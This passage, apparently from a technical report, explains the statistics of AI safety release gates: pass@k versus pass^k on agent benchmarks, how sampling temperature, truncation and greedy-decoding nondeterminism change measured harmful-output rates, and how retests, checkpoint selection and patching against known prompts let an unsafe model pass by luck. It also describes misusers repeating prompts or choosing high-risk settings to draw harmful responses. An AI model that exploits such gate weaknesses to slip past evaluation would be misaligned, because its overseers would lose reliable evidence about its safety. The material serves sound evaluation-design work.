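Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs. Many published scores come from a single run of each task. In this experiment, such scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten repetitions. One configuration of the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a gate that required 25%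 on a single run could have passed or failed that configuration by luck.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. In each task, the model talks to a simulated user and changes records in a test database. To pass, it must leave the database in the right state without unwanted changes. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

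The last column of this table shows what the all-k score would have been if every task had the same success rate.

| Agent and test | Single-attempt success | k | All k succeed | All k succeed if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61% | 8 | about 25% | 1.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-Bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-Bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10.3% |
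| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, Thinkingbox | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Thinkingbox | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

The agents are much more consistent than the last column implies, because they complete some tasks almost every time and others almost never. They are still far less reliable than a buyer might expect from their single-attempt scores. Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on single attempts and 30 points behind when all 20 attempts must succeed.

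The choice of metric could reverse a gate's result. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so it would pass a gate that required a pass@20 of 80%. It would fail a gate that required a pass^20 of 80%, because it completed only 10.9% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

Ye and colleagues found that pass@3 can also conceal differences between models. They compared 14 models on the 199 Claw-Eval tasks that don't involve images or video. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a pass@3 of 82.9%, but their pass^3 scores were 67.8% and 57.8%.

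They then tested three models in a less reliable environment, where each call to an outside service had up to a 60% chance of returning an error or stalling. Pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three, pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. A gate based on pass@3 would have shown little sign of the problem. The experiment suggests that an all-k score measured with services that never fail will overstate the reliability of a product whose services sometimes do.

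Requiring all k trials to pass magnifies faults in the test as well as in the model. If the test environment causes 1% of runs to fail, a perfect agent's pass^20 falls to 82%. In Thinkingbox, a language model plays the user, and Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its replies for claims that contradicted or went beyond the facts it had. They flagged 6.3%, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled. Some of these mistakes may have made an agent fail, so part of the drop in scores at k = 20 may come from the simulated user. A team using such a test should read the transcripts of any task that an agent failed only once or twice in 20 attempts.

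A grader that checks too little has the opposite effect. For 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right change and then tells the customer something false still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after issuing a return without the confirmation the shop's policy requires. Twenty passes in a row are evidence of reliability only on what the grader checks.

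Training can change pass@k and pass^k by very different amounts. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and was almost zero at k = 20, while pass^k improved more noticeably. They conclude that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do.

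Another reason to use pass@k in a dangerous-capability gate is that further training might make an occasional success routine. A model that completes an attack once in 20 attempts has shown that it can do it, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can try to train it further. Milletarì and Kundu caution, however, that pass@k does not predict or limit what a model will achieve after training. A low pass@20 is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned version would also fail.

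### Choosing k

The published tests above use k from 3 to 20, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a gate's k should reflect how often people will repeat a request after release. Suppose the team's chatbot gives a harmful response to a prompt 1 in 1,000 times, the highest rate the team tolerates. Someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmful response, and with 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the team has to lower its tolerable rate to about 1 in 10,000.

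For a behaviour gate, k is the number of times the same request is likely to recur before something stops it. If the harm falls only on the person asking, the team can count one user's retries. If a single harmful response could spread to everyone, as working weapon instructions could, the team should count all users' attempts together.

For a dangerous-capability gate, k should be the number of attempts a determined misuser could make. That number depends on the price of an attempt, the limits on each account and how quickly the developer would notice. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 87% in 200. A gate with k = 10 would therefore greatly understate the danger from someone who can make 200 attempts. An attacker might get only one attempt at a real network before the defenders react, but could first practise many times on a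 copy.

In both gates, a smaller k makes release easier, because fewer trials give the model fewer chances to do something harmful. The team should therefore choose k before testing and publish its reasons. Extending the results to a k larger than the number of trials run requires further assumptions, which a later section covers.

Once the team has chosen k, it can turn the all-k requirement into an ordinary pass/fail gate by treating the k responses to each prompt as a single trial, which passes only if all k are safe. If it draws 299 prompts at random, collects 100 responses to each and finds no harmful ones, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such prompts would produce a harmful response in 100 attempts. This holds even if responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, because each prompt counts only once. To make the same claim while allowing one prompt to fail,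 the team needs 473 prompts.

The zero-failure version requires 29,900 responses, about ten times as many as the team's original gate, and the model fails if any of them is harmful. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 on every prompt, a tenth of the rate the gate is designed to exclude, would still fail the gate 26% of the time. Generating this many chat responses may be practical, but 29,900 agent runs of ten minutes each would take 208 days of machine time. A team testing agents would have to run many copies at once, justify a smaller k, or accept a weaker claim.

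## How does sampling temperature change what a pass means?

Temperature can change a model's failure rate by a factor of a thousand without any change to the model itself, so a pass at one temperature may be very weak evidence about another. For each new token, a language model gives every candidate token a score, z. Software divides the scores by the temperature, T, and converts them to probabilities:

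probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T), where the sum runs over all candidates j

At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores and favours the most likely tokens, while a higher one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. The formula can't be used at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

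Suppose a model answering a harmful request has only two options for its first token, a safe one that begins a refusal and an unsafe one that begins a harmful answer. At T = 1 the unsafe token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its odds are 1 to 999. Dividing the scores by T raises those odds to the power 1/T:

odds of the unsafe token = (1/999)^(1/T)

| Temperature | Probability of the unsafe token | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
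|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 19,000 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 100 | almost 0% |

This model would almost always pass the team's zero-failure gate at T = 0.5. If the product then ran at T = 1, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

Lowering the temperature can make an unsafe output more likely. If the unsafe token has a 60% chance at T = 1, it has a 69% chance at T = 0.5 and a 100% chance at T = 0.

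Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Under top-p truncation, the software keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the safe token in the table meets that threshold on its own, so the unsafe token's probability falls to exactly zero. Raising the temperature to 1.5 wouldn't change this, because the safe token would still have a 99% probability. So passing a test with truncation on is no evidence about this failure in a product that leaves truncation off.

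The two-token formula can't convert a measured failure rate from one temperature to another, because a real response depends on hundreds of draws. Some harms become less likely at higher temperatures, because a high temperature can garble a harmful answer just as it can a useful one. Suppose a working set of instructions needs 50 particular tokens in a row, each with a 99% chance at T = 1. The model gets all 50 right 61% of the time at T = 1, 93% of the time at T = 0.7 and only 10% of the time at T = 1.5. The effect would usually be weaker for real instructions, which can be worded in many ways.

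### Repeating a prompt at temperature zero

If decoding is truly deterministic, 1,000 repeats of a prompt count as one trial, because every response will be the same. The team's design of 100 prompts with 30 responses each would then give only 100 trials.

Using 3,000 different prompts avoids that problem. If none of them gets a harmful response at T = 0, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such prompts would get one under greedy decoding. This is useful for a product that uses greedy decoding. But the model in the table would pass a greedy test of any size, even if it had the same 1-in-1,000 flaw on every prompt.

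Greedy decoding (T = 0) is even less suitable for a dangerous-capability gate. Suppose a model's most likely approach to an attack fails, but it finds a working one in 5% of attempts at T = 1. Over 100 such attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. At T = 0, it would repeat the same failed approach 100 times, so its pass@100 would be zero.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

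Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide for developers, states that a temperature of 0 always gives the same output. That follows from the formula, but commercial systems often give different outputs for the same prompt even at 0. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Rounding errors are tiny, so they usually change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. But once one token differs, the rest of the response may differ too.

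Horace He requested 1,000 responses at T = 0 from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then replaced the underlying routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The replacements made the system slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

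Even with this variation, 1,000 repeats are not 1,000 independent trials, because responses produced at the same moment share the same server conditions. A test run during light traffic may also never produce the batch sizes that occur in heavy traffic. Rounding would not reveal the flaw in the two-token example either, because odds of 999 to 1 are much too far from a tie. The safest approach is to count each prompt once at T = 0, however many responses the team collects.

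Larsen found the same kind of variation in smaller models. With five random seeds at T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text every time for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The seed shouldn't affect greedy decoding, so Larsen suspects that rounding in batched processing causes the variation.

### Do models fail more often at higher temperatures?

Larsen directly tested how temperature affects refusals, using 491 harmful requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, another public test set. Each of the four models answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Larsen turned off truncation, which can hide rare outcomes. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

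| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

All four models were less consistent at T = 1 than at T = 0, but full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that high-temperature responses may be too incoherent to count as help, as we would expect from the 50-token example. T = 1 would therefore look like the most dangerous setting to a tester who measured only consistency, and the safest to one who counted only full compliance.

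The judge caused some of the label changes. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 prompts. So at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at T = 0 came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other Qwen 2.5 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, though prompts that get identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise. A gate should fix and report the judge's temperature as well as the model's.

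Larsen also estimated how many responses to collect per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, a single response matched the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. With three responses, agreement at T = 1 rose to 94.8%. Larsen recommends one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

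Those numbers are enough for a benchmark that gives each prompt one label, but too small for a safety gate, because a majority label hides occasional harmful responses. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 20% of the time and otherwise refuses, a test that takes the majority of five responses will label it a refusal 94% of the time. Someone who sends the prompt five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses.

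Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected more responses to fewer prompts. The study tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. It collected 100 responses per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8.

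Broadwater compared temperatures using the same prompts and an equal number of responses at each temperature. Equal numbers matter whenever a tester counts prompts with at least one failure. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has an 87% chance of showing a failure in 100 responses but a 33% chance in 20, so a lower temperature could look more dangerous just because it was sampled more.

The failure rates of three models barely changed with temperature, but GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8. A companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that failures became more common at higher temperatures in the four-model test. It doesn't give each model's rate, and the matched comparison is better evidence.

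Both papers also report a preliminary run on Gemma 3N E4B with a different set of prompts. Its failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. On the 90 main prompts, the same model failed 19.5% of the time at T = 0. Changing the prompts therefore changed the failure rate much more than changing the temperature did.

### What counted as a failure

Broadwater's judge, GPT-4o mini, counted a response as a failure if it was harmful, was gibberish, or didn't clearly refuse a harmful request. Safe responses that changed the subject without explicitly refusing therefore counted as failures. The rates below are for T = 0.

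| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful responses and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful responses, missing refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

A gate with a 6% limit on the observed rate would pass both models under the first definition, only GPT-OSS-20B under the second, and neither under the third.

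The definitions also help explain why GPT-OSS-20B seemed to improve at higher temperatures. Harmful responses and missing refusals accounted for only 1.7 percentage points of its failure rate at T = 0. The rate fell by about 5 points at T = 0.8, so even if both had disappeared, at least 3 points of the fall must have come from less gibberish. Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop, and Cohere's guide warns that repetition may mean the temperature is too low. Such output would fit the judge's definition of gibberish, which includes repetitive nonsense. For a gate that tests only for harmful instructions, this result therefore shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-OSS-20B is safer at T = 0.8.

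Broadwater also argues that testing each prompt only a few times makes models look safer than they are. With three responses per prompt at T = 0, Gemma 3N E4B had an average safety score of 0.978 out of 1, but applying the study's scoring rules to the labels from 100 responses per prompt gives about 0.88. The number of responses can't explain this gap, because the average over three responses is an unbiased estimate of the average over 100, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large. The cause is probably some other difference, perhaps in how the study graded or combined the responses. Collecting more responses reveals more prompts that fail at least once and makes the average more precise, but it doesn't systematically change the average.

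Neither experiment shows how temperature affects the strongest models of 2026. Larsen's models were all small, and the most capable one in Broadwater's test was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Larsen's least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, so the overall rates may be a poor guide to requests for weapons instructions.

### Which settings a gate should test

A behaviour gate should test the model at the settings the product will use, such as T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Testing at a higher temperature can reveal failures in fewer trials, but a pass there doesn't guarantee a pass at the product's settings. In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes the failure about ten times as common, so 300 trials at T = 1.5 would seem to be as informative as 3,000 at T = 1. In the 50-token example, the same change makes the harmful answer about one-sixth as common,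 so a test at T = 1.5 would be too lenient.

For a dangerous-capability gate, the team should use the permitted setting that gives the model the best chance of success over the planned number of attempts. Finding that setting requires a pilot run, because the best temperature for one attempt may not be the best for 100.

Many users of the newest models can't choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't set a temperature for those two. Anthropic has also restricted these settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, accepted either temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. OpenRouter, a service that forwards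 requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports either setting, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists both as ignored.

A fixed temperature makes a gate simpler because the tester and the public use the same setting, but it can mislead a tester who doesn't notice it. For example, OpenRouter ignores a request for T = 0 on Claude Opus 4.7, so the model runs at its default settings while the tester's records show a greedy test. Returning an error is safer, and GPT-6 Astra does this when a request includes a temperature, according to a warning for users of LiteLLM, a library for calling many models.

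Software between the tester and the model can cause the same problem. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), Agno's toolkit for building AI agents used to treat a temperature of 0 as if it had been left blank, so Claude ran at its default, near 1. The team should record the settings that reached the model as well as the ones it requested. It can also check by repeating a few prompts. The greedy responses in He's test were identical for the first 102 tokens, so if responses to the same prompt differ within the first few words, the model probably isn't using greedy decoding.

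Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, has become the setting that users can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always thinks before answering and runs at "medium" effort by default, while Claude Opus 5 ran at "high". A team that tested both Claude models at their defaults would be comparing different effort levels. Using the same level for both wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level.

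The team should treat each permitted setting as a separate stratum, a group of trials with its own failure count and upper limit. Suppose it divides 3,000 trials equally among Astra's five effort levels and sees no failures. The upper limit on the average failure rate is 0.1%, but the limit for any single level is 0.5% because each had only 600 trials. A model that fails 0.5% of the time at "max" and never at the other levels would pass this test 5% of the time, and a misuser who found the weakness could always choose "max".

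Applying the 0.1% limit to every temperature level requires 2,995 trials without a failure at each, or 14,975 in total. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at every level, a tenth of the limit, would pass all five only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 7,752 trials at each level raises that to 96%, but requires 38,760 trials in total. The developer could instead offer fewer levels, which would reduce both the testing and the settings a misuser could choose from.

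An average across temperatures is enough when the harm, such as occasional bad medical advice, falls on ordinary users who don't choose a temperature to cause it. The team should then weight each temperature by its expected share of use and recalculate the average if the default temperature changes.

If users can set the temperature, the gate needs to cover the range available to them. The team can't test every value in that range, but it could test both ends and several points between them, or restrict the range before release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce any restriction, because users run the model on their own computers. Its gate should cover high temperatures and untruncated sampling even if the developer recommends neither.

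## What happens when a model faces many tests or repeated attempts?

A 5% limit on false passes covers only one attempt. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the team's tolerable rate, and the team repeats its 3,000-trial test with new prompts each time the model doesn't pass. The chance of at least one pass is 23% over five attempts (1 − 0.95^5) and 51% over 14, so a team that kept retesting would eventually release the model.

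Retesting also helps good models pass. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing on the first attempt, and allowing a second raises that chance to 93%. A gate can therefore allow retests, as long as its design accounts for them.

### Hidden retests

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in its training. Even if the team tests each checkpoint only once, testing many of them gives it many chances to get a pass by luck. If 20 checkpoints all have exactly the tolerable failure rate and each is tested on its own prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

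Picking the best score also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each answers a separate set of 1,000 prompts. A typical checkpoint fails about ten times, but the best of the 20 fails between four and five times on average, so its measured failure rate is less than half its true rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro and found that the winner's score could be too optimistic. Correcting for this sometimes changed whether they concluded that a tuned prompt beat the default.

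A team can also keep adding trials until the upper limit is low enough to pass. The four designs in the earlier table range from no failures in 2,995 trials to three in 7,752, and each has a 5% false-pass probability if the team picks it in advance. Suppose the team starts with the first design and, whenever the model doesn't pass, adds enough trials to reach the next one. A model at the tolerable rate then has a 10.8% chance of passing by the fourth design. With no limit on the number of trials, that chance approaches 100%.

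Retesting a patched model on the same prompts can make its failure rate look much lower than it is. Suppose a model always fails on 30 of 3,000 prompts, and the team trains it to refuse those 30 without changing its other answers. A second run will show no failures, giving a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.1%, but the model will still fail on about 1% of new prompts. The old prompts are useful for checking that the fix worked, but the gate needs prompts that weren't used to develop the patch.

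### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% chance of a false pass among them. The chance of at least one false pass is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the attempts are related. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt requires 4,603 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 63% chance of passing each attempt and a 99% chance of passing at least one.

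The shares don't have to be equal. The team could allow 4% for the first attempt, which takes 3,218 clean trials, and 0.25% for each of four more attempts, each of which takes 5,989. The same good model would then pass the first attempt 72% of the time, and that attempt would need only slightly more trials than the original test.

Dividing the allowance among 20 checkpoints also gives 0.25% each, so the team would need up to 119,780 trials in total. The team would need far fewer gate trials if it chose one checkpoint using development prompts and then tested only that one on 2,995 new prompts. The choice can't bias the result if the gate's prompts didn't influence the choice.

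A budget of attempts has to count every test that could have led to a release, including tests of discarded versions. If the attempts run out without a pass, the team has to hold the model back. Thorough retraining might justify a new budget, but someone other than the developer should decide that, because otherwise the developer could reset the count with any small patch.

### Can a team reuse its prompts?

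Three attempts at 1.67% each need 4,093 prompts per attempt, or 12,279 in total if every attempt uses new prompts. Whether the team can reuse one set instead depends on what the developers learn from a failed attempt.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that improve themselves by repeatedly testing changes on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject each change, with no scores or examples, so later changes can depend on the benchmark only through earlier decisions. REUSE counts every possible sequence of decisions and divides the error allowance among all the tests that could follow.

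If a release gate stops at the first pass, a second attempt happens only after one failed attempt, and a third only after two. The developers could in principle choose all three versions in advance, so the prompts have no influence on which versions they submit. The team can therefore use the same 4,093 prompts for all three attempts, provided the developers never see the prompts, the responses or the number of failed responses.

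More feedback requires more prompts. Suppose the testers also reveal which of five harm categories had the most failures. There are five possible histories before the second attempt and 25 before the third. Counting the first attempt, that makes 31 possible tests, each with an allowance of 0.16%, and the team would need 6,427 prompts. If the developers can read the transcripts, the number of possible histories is practically unlimited, and each attempt needs new prompts.

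In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds and used the same evaluation set throughout. Across 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, a rule that kept the best-scoring change accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, about 19% of all it accepted. With 10,000 examples, it still accepted 71 such changes.

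Dividing a 5% allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated these mistakes, as did REUSE. But with 2,000 examples, equal division improved the program's accuracy by only 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. REUSE probably did better because it gives much more of the allowance to early rounds.

These results are strong evidence against simply keeping the best score, but weaker evidence that reusing the benchmark did much harm. Equal division doesn't correct for reuse and still made no mistakes, and even an uncorrected 5% test of each change accepted only four bad ones. Sun and colleagues also cite studies in which reused benchmarks caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. None of this evidence involved safety tests, and developers who patch a model against particular failures adapt to the prompts much more directly.

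### Wald's sequential test

A team can check its results after every trial if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence for either hypothesis is strong enough.

The team chooses an unsafe failure rate, here 1 in 1,000, and a safe one, here 1 in 10,000. It then tracks the likelihood ratio of the unsafe rate to the safe one, which starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, and each failure multiplies it by 10.

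The model passes if the ratio falls to 1/20, and the team holds it back if the ratio reaches 10. However long the test runs, a model at the unsafe rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing, and a model at the safe rate has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being held back.

| Failures so far | Model passes at trial | Team holds it back if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | – |
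| 1 | 5,885 | 1 |
| 2 | 8,443 | 2,559 |
| 3 | 11,001 | 5,117 |

On a graph of failures against trials, the two thresholds are parallel lines that rise by one failure every 2,558 trials. Suppose the first failure comes at trial 1,200. The ratio rises to 3.4 and testing continues. The model passes if it reaches trial 5,885 without another failure. A second failure at trial 2,000 would raise the ratio to 16.5, and the team would hold the model back. If the second failure came at trial 4,000, the ratio would be 2.7 and testing would continue.

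With these thresholds, a model at the tolerable rate passes 4.8% of the time, and its test lasts about 2,200 trials on average. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials passes 96% of the time after about 4,100 trials on average. The fixed gate that allows two failures passes that model about as often but needs 6,294 trials. The sequential test has no maximum length, but the team can set one and hold back any model that hasn't passed by then. Doing so can't increase false passes.

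Wald's standard thresholds are slightly looser. For limits of 5% on false passes and 10% on false rejections, the thresholds are 0.05/0.9 and 0.95/0.1. They meet those limits only approximately, and in this example a model at the tolerable rate would pass 5.3% of the time.

*AgentAssay* applies the same test to AI agents but presumes that the agent is acceptable. In its example, a good agent succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 80%, and the test allows a 5% chance of rejecting the good agent and a 10% chance of passing the bad one. A safety gate would normally put the stricter limit on false passes. The paper gives an average of 52 trials for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. However, its formulas give about 54 for both, which would still be about half as many trials as the fixed-length test.

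### Confidence bounds that stay valid at every look

Wald's test gives a pass/fail verdict but no upper limit on the failure rate. To get one, the team can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of confidence intervals that is valid over an unlimited time. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate, so the team can stop testing at any time.

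*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one. It divides the total error allowance δ among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The shares δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The interval after n trials is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). This interval is wider than necessary for rare failures because it allows for the much greater variability of rates near 50%. The team would need about 19 million trials without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000.

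Extending Wald's ratio works much better. The team averages the probability of its results over a range of possible failure rates, then divides by their probability at the tolerable rate. The model passes if this ratio reaches 20 while the observed failure rate is below the tolerable rate. Without the second condition, a model that fails far too often would also pass, because the range includes high failure rates. If the team weights the possible rates by a Beta(1, 10,000) distribution, whose average is about 1 in 10,000, the model can pass after 3,278 trials with no failures or 6,270 with one. To get an upper limit on the failure rate at any point, the team repeats the calculation with other rates in place of the tolerable one and takes the highest rate not yet ruled out.

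A bad choice of these weights, which resemble a Bayesian prior, means the test needs more trials, but the false-pass probability is still at most 5%. With equal weight on every rate from 0 to 1, the model needs 12,417 clean trials to pass.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes its version of this method as betting. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. In the paper's simulations, the method wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time. The trials don't have to be independent, but an unacceptable model's chance of failing the next trial must stay at or above the tolerable rate, whatever the earlier results were. Repeated responses to one prompt can break that condition, because a run of clean responses makes another clean one more likely.

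*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes the Bayesian view that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. This is correct, but it doesn't limit how often a model at the tolerable rate passes. With a uniform prior, a gate that requires a 95% posterior probability of acceptability would pass models at almost the same points as the four fixed designs, so checking at all four points would again produce false passes about 11% of the time. The paper also warns that choosing test items based on earlier results can undermine the method, as can changes in the model during the test.

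### When every harm category has to pass

A release usually depends on several tests, but the team doesn't always have to divide its error allowance among them. Suppose the team has ten harm categories, such as weapons and self-harm, and tolerates a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each. Each category needs its own 2,995 clean trials, like the reasoning-effort levels in the previous section.

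If the model has to pass all ten tests, the team can allow the full 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model in each test. A model that is unacceptable on weapons can be released only if it passes the weapons test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other nine tests can only make its release less likely.

The team does need to divide the allowance if passing one category is enough to release something. For example, the team might enable each product feature once the model passes the matching test. If all ten categories were exactly at the tolerable rate, there would be a 40% chance of wrongly enabling at least one feature. Dividing the allowance gives 0.5% per category, which requires 5,296 clean trials in each. The same applies if the team publishes ten upper limits and claims 95% confidence that all of them are correct.

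*AgentAssay* applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction to its test suites. The tester declares a failure on the test with the smallest of m p-values only if that value is below α/m, then compares the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on. The correction makes sense there because the null hypothesis is that the agent is acceptable, so each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. In a safety gate with the same null hypothesis, however, the correction would make it easier for a bad model to pass.

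Requiring every category to pass also makes false rejections more common, as it did with effort levels. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials in every category passes all ten tests only 5% of the time if each test allows no failures, but 92% of the time if each allows up to three failures in 7,752 trials.

### Several noisy tests of one property

Some suites contain many imperfect tests of the same property, and Marco Pollanen models them in *The Price of Correlated Tests* (October 2026). In his model, a developer has 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones, and releases only those that pass every test. Each test passes a bad candidate 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. These numbers are assumptions, and the results are calculated from them, not measured on real release gates.

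If the tests are independent, a bad candidate passes eight of them with probability 0.3^8 and a good one with probability 0.95^8. On average, 0.07 bad candidates and 6.6 good ones pass, so just over 99% of those that pass are good. With seven tests, only 97% would be good.

Real tests often share blind spots, so a flaw that escapes one is likely to escape others. Pollanen represents this with a hidden score for each candidate on each test:

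score = √ρ × (a part shared by all tests) + √(1 − ρ) × (a part specific to this test)

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and the candidate passes if its score is above a threshold. For a bad candidate, the shared part represents how hard its flaw is for the whole suite to detect. The table shows how many tests the developer needs if 99% of passing candidates must be good.

| Latent correlation ρ | Tests needed | Good candidates that pass all of them |
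|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

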